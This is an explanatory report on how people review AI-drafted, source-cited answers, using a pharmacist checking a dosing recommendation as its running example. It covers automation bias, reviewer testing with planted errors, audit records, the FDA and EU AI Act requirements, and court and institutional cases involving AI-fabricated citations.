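A reviewer who reads the tool's answer first may find it hard to think of a different one. "Cognitive forcing" refers to designs that make people think when they make a decision, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants in *To Trust or to Think*. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and got a quarter of the main ingredients wrong. In one forcing design, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then change their minds. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the last they had to click to see it. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

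| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply a drop from about 72% to about 67% in those cases ((0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67).

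The table pools the three designs, so it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the least popular with participants, and a busy reviewer may skip a step they dislike.

Picking an ingredient from a list takes seconds, but a pharmacist who writes a complete dosing recommendation before opening the draft has already done the work the tool was meant to save. It is quicker to note the patient's relevant conditions and the expected dose range before reading the draft. If the tool also grades how well each passage supports its claim, it can hide that grade until the pharmacist has given their own. This would avoid the problem at TREC, where human judges may have moved their grades towards GPT-4o's because they could see them.

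### Reading around the passage and searching outside it

A cited sentence can match the tool's claim even though the next paragraph limits it to certain patients. The pharmacist should read the text around the passage, the heading above it and the guideline's statement of scope. This takes longer, but in the CSIRO experiment the whole article seemed to help most when an answer drew on several parts of it. Tools can save some of this time by opening the document at the right page, as AVA does, instead of showing only the excerpt.

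The clinic also has to require a search outside the cited documents, because reading more of an old guideline won't reveal the new edition. Checks on whether guidelines are still in force don't need repeating for every answer. If each check takes five minutes, checking all 40 guidelines in the corpus once a week takes 200 minutes, while checking separately for each of the 100 answers would take 500. The pharmacist can then consult a dated list of the results, and go to the publisher only when the list is old or the decision is serious.

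The list covers only documents the clinic already has. To find a missing source, the pharmacist has to search using the patient's details rather than the tool's wording. That search takes a lot of work and is never complete, as the government attorneys' survey of state laws showed, so it makes sense mainly for answers already chosen for full review. Professional fact-checkers also look beyond the page they are checking, which supports the general idea, but they were judging websites. No experiment described so far measured how many outdated or inapplicable sources a required search would catch.

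### Adding a second reviewer or a specialist

Two reviewers working separately should catch more errors than one. If each catches 60% and their misses are unrelated, they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% together and catch 84%. In practice some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% on average, but together they catch

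$$1-\left(\tfrac12\times0.1^2+\tfrac12\times0.7^2\right)=75\%.$$

If both see only the cited passage from a withdrawn guideline, the second reviewer adds nothing to the check for currency.

The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) tested this kind of independence in data extraction for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. They compared two people extracting data from papers independently with one person extracting it and another checking. Extraction followed by checking took about 36% less time but produced about 22% more errors. A pharmacist who checks a model's draft is in the same position as the person who checked a colleague's work, although the experiment did not involve AI.

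Few organisations can afford a second reviewer for every answer, because this doubles the staff time. A second reviewer is most useful where expert judgements vary most, as they did on factual correctness in the medical evaluation by Kim and colleagues.

Some disagreements need a specialist rather than another generalist. The clinic could decide in advance to send a case to a kidney specialist if the guideline excludes the patient, if two current sources conflict, or if the pharmacist answers "can't tell". Without such rules, a reviewer under pressure has an incentive to settle the matter alone.

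The specialist needs the patient's record as well as the draft. The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) reports in *Building better frontline services* on Medguard, a research system that looked for prescribing problems in real patient data. Experts reviewed 277 cases. The system detected every known problem, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was in reasoning about the individual patient, not in medical knowledge. Medguard was not built to answer questions from guidelines, but a specialist who saw only its output would lack the patient information it had handled badly.

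### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into the queue and counting how many they find. It can't work this out from their ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. Airports do something similar with security staff, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

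The clinic should also include sound answers in the tests, checked as carefully as the planted errors, because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every error. It should tell pharmacists that they will be tested, but not when, and reveal each planted error after they have made their decision. It must keep all test answers out of real patients' records, whatever the pharmacist decides.

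Suppose a pharmacist catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The observed detection rate is 60%, but 20 is a small number. An exact 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end, $p_L$, is the rate at which 12 or more catches would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=12}^{20}\binom{20}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{20-i}=0.025.$$

The upper end is the catch rate at which 12 or fewer catches would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving for both ends gives about 36% and 81%, so the pharmacist may miss anywhere from about 19% to 64% of errors.

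| Planted errors caught | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

Even a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still miss one in six in the long run. A test this small is also a poor way to compare people. If a colleague catches 16 of the 20, the difference looks large, but two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors in the long run would differ by four or more about a quarter of the time. A manager who ranked staff by these scores would often be ranking them on chance differences. The clinic could pool results from several reviewers to judge the procedure as a whole, though the interval will be somewhat too narrow if everyone gets the same planted errors.

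### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The 60% also depends on which errors the clinic planted. Suppose ten of the 20 errors were altered wordings, five were outdated guidelines and five were guidelines that didn't cover the patient. A pharmacist who catches all ten altered wordings, two of the outdated guidelines and none of the inapplicable ones has caught 12 of 20, or 60%. If the clinic had planted only altered wordings, the same pharmacist would have scored 100%.

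Altered wordings are the easiest test cases to make, since someone only has to change a number or turn "may" into "should". Testing for an outdated source requires an old document and a question whose answer changed in the new edition. Testing for an inapplicable source requires a realistic patient record containing the fact that makes the source inapplicable. A clinic that relies on altered wordings because they are easy to make will mostly measure the judgement its pharmacists already make best.

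Invented errors may also be more obvious than a model's own. Most of the unsupported claims that Zhang and colleagues found in Claude Opus 5's answers were small added details rather than plain contradictions. The best errors to plant are therefore real ones that someone caught earlier, with the names and dates changed. These still include only errors that somebody noticed, so to learn about the others, the clinic would need specialists to review a random sample of approved answers from scratch.

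If a tenth of the answers in the queue contain planted errors, reviewers may become more watchful than they would be with a tool that is nearly always right, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planting fewer errors avoids this, but the test takes longer. At one planted error in every 100 answers, this clinic would need almost four years to collect 200 results.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

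Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that advises people on matters such as benefits, debt and housing, built a similar review into its assistant, Caddy. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the original process. An adviser helping a client asks Caddy a question, and Caddy drafts an answer with links to the government's website and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor edits the draft and marks it with a thumbs up or down. According to the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments.

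Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended the supervisor's approval step when asked whether the money would be better spent on training staff. In *Building Caddy* (2025), published by SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities, he calls the supervisor a crucial safeguard where accuracy is paramount. The approval also keeps the service within the rules for regulated immigration advice, because an accredited person gives the advice rather than Caddy.

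Six local offices took part in the pilot. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and response times fell from ten minutes to four. The government's summary, *Caddy*, says the 80% figure comes from a randomised trial, in which advisers with Caddy were also twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls and that advisers themselves reported whether they had resolved the issue.

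Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate, which it isn't unless supervisors catch every error and never reject a good draft. If supervisors detected errors as well as the people given the full article in the CSIRO experiment, an 80% approval rate would mean that about 17% of all drafts and 5% to 6% of approved ones were wrong. If they did only as well as the people who read a model's explanation, about 47% of all drafts and more than a third of approved ones would be wrong. Supervisors at Citizens Advice know their subject, so the second possibility is unlikely, but the approval rate can't rule it out. Planting a few hundred errors, or reviewing a sample of approved answers again, would give a much better idea of how many errors supervisors miss.

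Supervisors became a bottleneck in the pilot, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. Citizens Advice began exploring this for experienced advisers. It also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review. This would save time on common questions, but an answer about a benefit rate can become wrong when rates change in April, and an answer that suited one client may not suit another. Each stored answer would therefore need an expiry date and a statement of who it covers.

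By September 2026, *Building better frontline services* reported that over 40 offices were using Caddy, more than 70 others were waiting for it, and advisers gave it a 90% approval rating. That rating measures how much advisers like the tool, not how often supervisors accept its drafts. The page says that Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas the earlier government summary says people always review them. Citizens Advice may have relaxed the rule, or the two pages may describe the same rule differently.

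### Checking extracted data in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews provide a closer comparison between human work and human checking of a model's work. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner et al., 2025) compared the two within six ongoing reviews. In one arm, versions of Claude extracted data and a person verified the results. In the other, people did all the work. Across 63 studies and 9,341 pieces of data, the arm with Claude had slightly fewer errors (9.0% against 11.0%) and about the same rate of major errors (2.5% against 2.7%). It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing data was the most common error in both arms.

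This is encouraging evidence that people can check a model's output faster than they can produce the same material, without losing accuracy. But the task was easier than the pharmacist's, because the checker knew which paper the data should come from and had a list of what to look for, and the review team had already decided which studies applied to its question. The result therefore supports using people to check whether sources are faithfully represented, but provides little evidence on how well they can judge whether sources are current or applicable.

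Cochrane and other organisations that produce systematic reviews support guidance called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Under this guidance, a review's authors remain responsible for the finished work and for the decision to use AI, and they should show that the AI won't compromise the review's rigour. So a team that uses a different model to extract other kinds of data can't rely on the six reviews in Gartlehner's test alone.

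### AVA and the time it saved

AVA makes checking easy and optional for its users, who are mostly readers rather than reviewers. Clicking a citation opens the report at the relevant page with the text highlighted. AVA also declines to answer when a verification model finds too little support in the reports. It declined 40% to 70% of questions when the library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after it grew to over 4,000. A refusal is a useful prompt to search elsewhere, but AVA can't use it to warn users that a newer document is missing from the library.

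Of the 20 people interviewed, 17 rated the usefulness of citation checking 5 out of 5, and none reported a claim that didn't match its source. They checked selectively, so this doesn't show how many mismatches there were. In a survey of 118 users, 82.2% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy, but this too is opinion rather than an independent check.

The evidence that AVA saved time is weak. Karnatak and colleagues randomly gave 2,212 people immediate access and made 552 wait. Those with access did not report saving significantly more time through AI tools than those without. Only 243 people with access and 121 without it completed the final survey, and most of those without access were using other AI tools, so the study largely compared AVA with those tools.

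The paper's abstract links regular use of AVA to savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, but the results table gives 1.8 to 3.3 hours, and neither of the table's figures is statistically significant at the 5% level. These estimates compare people who returned to AVA with people who used it only once. Both groups reported smaller savings from AI at the end of the study than at the start, but the returning users' savings fell less. Those users also chose to return, perhaps because AVA suited their work.

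### Rating an answer on twelve scales

Some organisations may want a score for each answer as well as a decision. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, developed a questionnaire with 12 items, each on a five-point scale. It builds on a list of qualities by Gienapp and colleagues and covers:

- logical structure and consistent formatting
- breadth and depth of coverage
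- consistency with the source and consistent language
- whether readers can verify the information in the source, whether it fits the user's intent, and correct language
- clear language and prominent key information
- repetition

Only people rate the four items that require opening the source: two on coverage, one on consistency with the source and one on verifiability. For the other eight items, a person can consult a language model's rating before deciding.

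In the final test, two people each rated four answers about one research paper, and one of them also saw GPT-4o's ratings and explanations. The intraclass correlation between their ratings was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.91. Judging from the reported statistics, this figure seems to measure agreement across the 12 rating items rather than across the four answers. If so, the raters broadly agreed on which qualities were strong and which were weak, but may not have agreed on which answer was best.

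Mangold and Hoffmann did not calculate agreement between people and the model. The rater who saw GPT-4o's scores found them very useful (5 out of 5) but only partly agreed with them (3 out of 5). GPT-4o's scores followed each item's definition closely but missed some formatting, such as points labelled (a), (b) and (c). The human rater strayed from the definitions, for example by marking an answer down for factual errors on an item that covered only whether the answer was on topic. A rater who does this may lower the agreement figure but still notice something important.

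The questionnaire is better suited to improving a tool than to approving its answers. Mangold and Hoffmann removed the item on factual correctness because they considered consistency with the source sufficient, and they treat source quality separately. An answer that faithfully repeats a withdrawn guideline could therefore get full marks for consistency and verifiability. Each rater also needed about two and a half hours for four answers, including reading the paper and completing a survey. The researchers recommend having at least two raters assess only a selection of answers.

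### When there is too much to review

These procedures take time, and organisations usually buy a drafting tool to save time. As the number of drafts grows, reviewers may start approving them as a matter of routine. If the pharmacist has two hours a day and a full review takes ten minutes, they can review 12 drafts. If 30 need approval in one day, each gets four minutes. Looking for a newer edition is then easy to skip, because nothing on the screen shows that the check wasn't done.

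If a pharmacist approved 80% of drafts last year and 98% this year, the tool may have improved or the pharmacist may have stopped checking them carefully. Reviewers' approval rates alone can't distinguish between the two, but planting errors in some drafts can help.

Reviewing only a sample of answers protects the quality of each review and shows the organisation roughly how often the tool fails. But patients whose answers aren't sampled get no protection from errors, so sampling suits text whose errors are easy to correct later. For doses, a limit on the number of reviews per day is safer. The other 18 answers then have to wait or go to another pharmacist, and the clinic has to accept the delay. The evidence that such limits reduce errors is indirect, and the results for the pathologists under time pressure were mixed.

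The remaining option is to stop using the tool for some tasks. If writing an answer from scratch takes $D$ minutes, reviewing a draft takes $R$, and reviewers reject a share $q$ of drafts and write those answers themselves, the tool saves time only if

$$R+qD<D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad R<(1-q)D.$$

In Caddy's case, an unaided answer takes ten minutes and supervisors reject 20% of drafts, so review has to take less than eight minutes to save time. In the trial it took four, well under that limit. If supervisors also spent five minutes checking that each source was current and applied to the client, the total would reach nine, and Caddy would take up more time than it saved. It might still be worth using if it found guidance that supervisors would have missed.

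Measuring only editing time can underestimate how long review takes. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes over 500 letters that AI drafted from debt advisers' calls with clients. More than 45% needed no changes, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser still has to read every letter and check it against their memory of the call, even if it turns out to need no changes. The adviser who took the call can do this quickly, but a pharmacist who has never met the patient has to open the record and the guideline first, and may then need less than a minute to write the sentence about the dose.

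## Recording the judgement and answering for it

Suppose the pharmacist approves the sentence about drug D and the patient later falls ill. The clinic will want to know how the sentence passed review, and may have up to three kinds of record. A log shows what the software did, such as which passages it retrieved and what it wrote. A signature identifies the person who took responsibility for the text. A reasoned judgement records what that person concluded about the source and why, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the check.

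Having one of these records does not mean having the others. The software writes its log whether or not anyone opens the guideline, and a pharmacist's signature looks the same after a ten-minute check as after a ten-second glance. Written reasons let a colleague check the judgement. If the pharmacist wrote that the scope statement on page 3 covers the patient, the colleague can open page 3 and see whether it does.

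### What the record needs

The software can record the query, the version of the corpus, the passages retrieved and the original draft. It should store the draft itself, because the same query may produce different wording after the next model update. A colleague can use the list of passages to work out whether the search missed a warning or the model left it out. The pharmacist then records which version of the source they checked and when, an answer and a reason for each of the three questions, any changes to the draft, and their name and the time.

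Here is a record for the version of the dosing example in which the patient has poor kidney function. The date is February 2026, when the guideline was still in force.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query | "BP still high after 4 weeks on 10 mg drug D. Next step?" |
| Corpus version | Prescribing guidelines, indexed 2 February 2026 |
| Passages retrieved | Drug D guideline, pages 14 (cited), 15 and 17; blood pressure guideline, pages 8 and 9 |
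| Tool's draft | "An increase to 20 mg daily may be considered after four weeks." |
| Source version and date checked | Drug D guideline, March 2021, corrected June 2024; checked 12 February 2026 |
| Does the source say this? | Yes. Page 14 has the same dose, the same interval and "may be considered". |
| Is the source current? | Yes. The publisher's website lists no later edition and no withdrawal. |
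| Does it apply to this patient? | No. Page 3 limits the guideline to adults with normal kidney function. The patient's blood test of 9 February shows poor function. |
| Changes made | Deleted the sentence. Searched for drug D with kidney disease, found nothing in force, and referred the case to a kidney specialist. |
| Reviewer and time | J. Marsh, pharmacist, 12 February 2026, 10:02 to 10:13 |

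The publisher replaced this guideline in April 2026. Someone auditing the record in October will find that the source is out of date, but can see that it was in force on the day of the decision. If the reviewer had only ticked "source current", the tick would look like a mistake. Recording the edition also lets staff search for every approval that relied on it if the publisher withdraws it, and recheck those patients.

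The pharmacist has to write the reasons. If the tool suggests them and the pharmacist clicks "accept", the clinic has no evidence of a judgement. A pharmacist can also write "no later edition" without having looked, but that entry is specific enough for a colleague to disprove, especially if the software saves a copy of the publisher's page. The clinic could have a second pharmacist repeat the checks behind a few records each month without seeing the first one's answers.

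Writing three short reasons might take two minutes per answer, which adds up to more than three hours a week for 100 answers. The clinic could keep the full record for answers that get a full review and a shorter one for the rest.

### A proposed audit log for clinical tools

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes a system that would keep much of the software's part of this record. The paper is conceptual and reports no prototype or test. The system would store each document in the corpus with its authors, date, version and strength of evidence. It would also log each update to the corpus, so an auditor could reconstruct which documents were available when it gave a particular answer. To produce an answer, it would retrieve passages, write a response that cites them, and have a second model check that the cited passages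 support the response.

Each log entry would contain a timestamp, identifiers for the user and the session, the query, the patient data that the system accessed, identifiers for the retrieved documents, the "inference chain" and an identifier for the final answer. To make tampering evident, the system would store a hash of each entry on a ledger shared between authorised institutions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint. In the simplest form of such a ledger, each hash also depends on the previous one:

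$$h_i=H(r_i,h_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ the hash before it and $H$ the function that computes the fingerprint. Someone who altered an old entry would have to recompute every later hash, and the other institutions' copies would no longer match.

The ledger protects the record from later changes, but it does not make the original entry true. Alu and Oluwadare illustrate their design with an imagined tool and a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool recommends 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight, cites the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline and labels the advice a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The 2021 guideline rates this recommendation as weak, because its panel downgraded it from the strong rating in the 2016 edition. The mistake is the paper's own, but a reviewer has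 to catch errors of this kind, and the ledger would preserve the wrong label unchanged.

The example log entry has no field for what the clinician concluded. The user identifier shows who asked the question, and the document identifiers show what the system retrieved, but nothing shows whether anyone opened a document or why the clinician accepted the answer. The patient data appear only as a hash, so an auditor who wanted to check the patient's kidney function would still need the hospital's record.

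The inference chain also needs caution, because the supporting sentences it lists may not show how the model reached its answer. The chain would include the sentences supporting each claim and any intermediate reasoning steps, and according to the paper, an auditor could use it to see exactly how the AI combined its facts. But a model can attach a suitable passage to an answer it already had, as Wallat and colleagues found with citations.

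Alu and Oluwadare plan to test the framework first on medical question sets and then with 50 to 60 clinicians, who would work with no AI, with an ordinary retrieval tool and with the new system. The clinician study would measure time, usability, mental load and trust. Higher trust would not show that clinicians caught more errors. A later phase would give better evidence of that by counting correct doses, avoided contraindications and decisions to override the AI. Adding the clinician's reasons to the log would let the researchers see whether those overrides were based on the source.

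### What US device law asks of the software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set the condition that software must let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Software that does not meet this condition is still lawful, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The condition does not require clinicians to do the review, though professional standards and negligence law may.

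The FDA's guidance on the condition, as transcribed by Innolitics, touches on all three judgements. It recommends making sources available to the user and identifying guidelines "with the date or version". It also suggests showing how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. In one example, a tool for advanced kidney disease meets the condition because it names its guidelines, explains how the patient fits them and points out missing data. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails, partly because users can't open the full study reports and partly because it doesn't show which studies best match the patient.

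A pharmacist could do all three checks with a tool that followed these recommendations. But the recommendations cover only what the software and its labelling provide, not any record of what the professional concluded.

The sepsis tool that Alu and Oluwadare imagine would probably fail the condition because it supports a time-critical decision, telling an emergency doctor to start treatment immediately. The full text may be one click away, but the doctor may not have time to read it.

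A reviewer's record needs to identify the exact version of a source, as the guidance's history shows. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a document of the same title, which corrected two pages by deleting a reference to time-critical decisions. The FDA's page dates the guidance only "January 2026". If a reviewer recorded just the title and month, an auditor could not tell which version the reviewer had read.

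### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. In the dosing example, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. Three articles relate to human review, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Mainly addressed to | What it requires |
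|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events relevant to risks and to monitoring |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures for the deployer to carry out | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

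The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, but does not specify how to show that an overseer was aware. The clinic could use planted errors for this, since they test what the pharmacist does rather than knowledge of automation bias.

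The Act sets a stricter standard for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* also requires logs that identify the people who verified the results. The same articles require neither a second reviewer nor the reviewer's name in the log for a high-risk dosing tool. Even for biometric matches, they don't require a record of why the reviewers accepted the result.

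Article 26 makes the clinic responsible for choosing a suitable person, but the European Commission's *Article 26* doesn't specify how to document this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and sets out their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where they can escalate a problem. This evidence would show that the clinic had set up a review, but the pharmacist's reasons would still be needed to show what happened in a particular case.

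None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the duties for these stand-alone systems were postponed from August 2026.

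Medical devices belong to the second group, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. A tool that recommends doses for individual patients may well count as a medical device, while a general search tool for guidelines may not. The list of stand-alone systems includes tools that help judges research the law, but not a law firm's own research tool.

According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline in August 2030. A clinic that buys a tool in 2029 therefore can't assume from the purchase date alone that the tool was built to these rules.

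Six months is also a short time to keep a log. If an incorrect dose harms a patient slowly, the clinic may delete the log before anyone suspects the tool. Six months is the Act's minimum, so the clinic can keep the log longer where data protection law allows. It can also keep the pharmacist's record with the patient's notes.

### What courts expect from the person who signs

Courts place the duty on a person more directly. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The signature therefore has a legal meaning that the pharmacist's initials may lack, but it does not show the court what the lawyer did to check.

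The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Before filing anything with a court, lawyers should review the AI's analysis and citations and correct misstatements of law or fact, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments. These checks cover most of a full review, including looking for sources the search never found. For other work, the amount of checking under the opinion depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read the rest. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

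Some judges wanted lawyers to make an explicit promise. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring them to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person would check any AI-written language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, reminding lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings.

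A practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force since February 2025, is more specific. If lawyers use generative AI to prepare written submissions, the author must state in the document that the cited authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings. The author can't rely solely on another generative AI tool to verify this. The note treats existence, accuracy and relevance separately, much as the clinic's three questions do with the pharmacist's judgements, but it doesn't explicitly require the author to say whether a later court has overruled a case. It also requires only a statement, so a lawyer could answer each point correctly without giving a reason.

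In England, the leading decision is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a housing claim, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI to find them, but the court did not accept her account and concluded that she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI. A dated record of her searches could have shown where the citations came from.

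In the other case, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist, and many of the real ones did not contain the quotations attributed to them or support the arguments they were cited for. Checking only that each case existed would have missed the errors in the citations of real cases.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or who rely on someone else's research, must check the results against authoritative sources. It also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their colleagues comply, and that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so. These leaders, as well as the person who signed, may therefore have to explain how checking was organised.

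### Approved documents with invented sources

Several recent failures involved documents that carried an institution's name or had passed formal review. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian business gave a government department a report on the country's welfare system that, according to Raconteur, contained three invented citations and an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte told the government that generative AI had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list, according to iAfrica, and later refunded part of its fee. The firm's name on the report was not evidence that anyone had opened the sources.

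South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. According to iAfrica, a letter from the civil rights group Article One identified at least six of the 67 listed sources as AI hallucinations. The minister in charge, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so some people had evidently been assigned to check the document.

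The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained AI-hallucinated sources. German researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, according to iAfrica, citing *Der Spiegel*. With about 5% of footnotes incorrect, a reader who checked ten at random would have had roughly a 58% chance of finding no errors (0.947 to the power of 10).

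The problem also affects the research that guidelines depend on. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University describes an audit of millions of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*. His team found more than 4,000 references to nonexistent studies in nearly 3,000 papers, and the number had grown twelvefold in three years. None of the errors had led to a correction or retraction. Topaz began the audit after an AI app inserted a false reference into one of his own papers. The reference got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

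These cases show that a false reference can get past authors, institutional approval and peer review. They are much weaker evidence about the review of retrieval-augmented text. Most involve invented references, which are the easiest fault to catch because a reviewer can usually find them by searching for the title, without reading the source, looking for a newer edition or knowing anything about a patient. A retrieval tool that links each claim to a stored document also makes invented references less likely. In many of the cases, nobody has shown that the false references came from a retrieval system rather than a general chatbot.

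The numbers don't give a failure rate for such systems either. The South African policy and the ENISA report attracted attention because they contained errors, so their share of false sources can't represent AI-assisted documents in general. The *Lancet* audit covered a much broader set of papers, but some were written without AI. If "millions" means at least two million, papers with invented references were at most about 0.15% of the total over the whole period.

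By comparison, Baethge and Jergas estimated that about 17% of citations in medical papers misrepresent the cited work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the other one counts papers rather than citations, but misrepresentation is probably much more common than invention. It attracts less attention because someone has to read both texts to find it.

Some of the responses focus on disclosure. Deloitte also gave the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador a health-care report containing false citations, and iAfrica reports that government contract documents there now require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI. A client can use these disclosures to decide where to look for errors. To find out whether a reviewer has already checked the citations, the client could ask for the review records for a random sample of them.

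### Whether responsibility falls on the right person

A requirement to review and sign may also shift blame onto someone who had little chance of preventing the error. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system by directing blame at the nearest human operator.

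One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. A pharmacist who sees a green mark beside a sentence from a withdrawn guideline is in a similar position. The mark shows that the words match, but the pharmacist may take it to mean that the advice is safe.

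In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

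Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Under this proposal, the clinic would have to test how many outdated and inapplicable sources its pharmacists catch before relying on their review as a safeguard.

Laux and Ruschemeier make a related criticism of European law in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can warn the pharmacist about over-reliance, but the clinic decides how many drafts the pharmacist must approve in a day. Article 26 requires the clinic to give overseers "necessary support", which could include enough time, though this isn't explicit.

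Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they are answerable for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Removing the reviewer's responsibility could therefore make the clinic's problem worse. But accountability can only help with errors that a person is able to find, and a pharmacist who has no access to the blood test can't check a patient's kidney function.

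Green's proposal also leaves work for an individual reviewer, who has to notice when a patient falls outside a guideline even if the institution has established that the tool is good enough to use. The High Court's approach in *Ayinde* allows for both individual and institutional oversight, because the court holds the lawyer responsible for the citations and asks the firm's leaders what they did to get them checked.

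How fair it is to blame a reviewer depends on what the reviewer could have found. If the people checking South Africa's policy had the bibliography and a few hours, they could have searched for all 67 titles, so the crumple-zone objection is weak in that case. The objection is much stronger if a clinic gives its pharmacist four minutes per draft and a tool that hides the scope statement.

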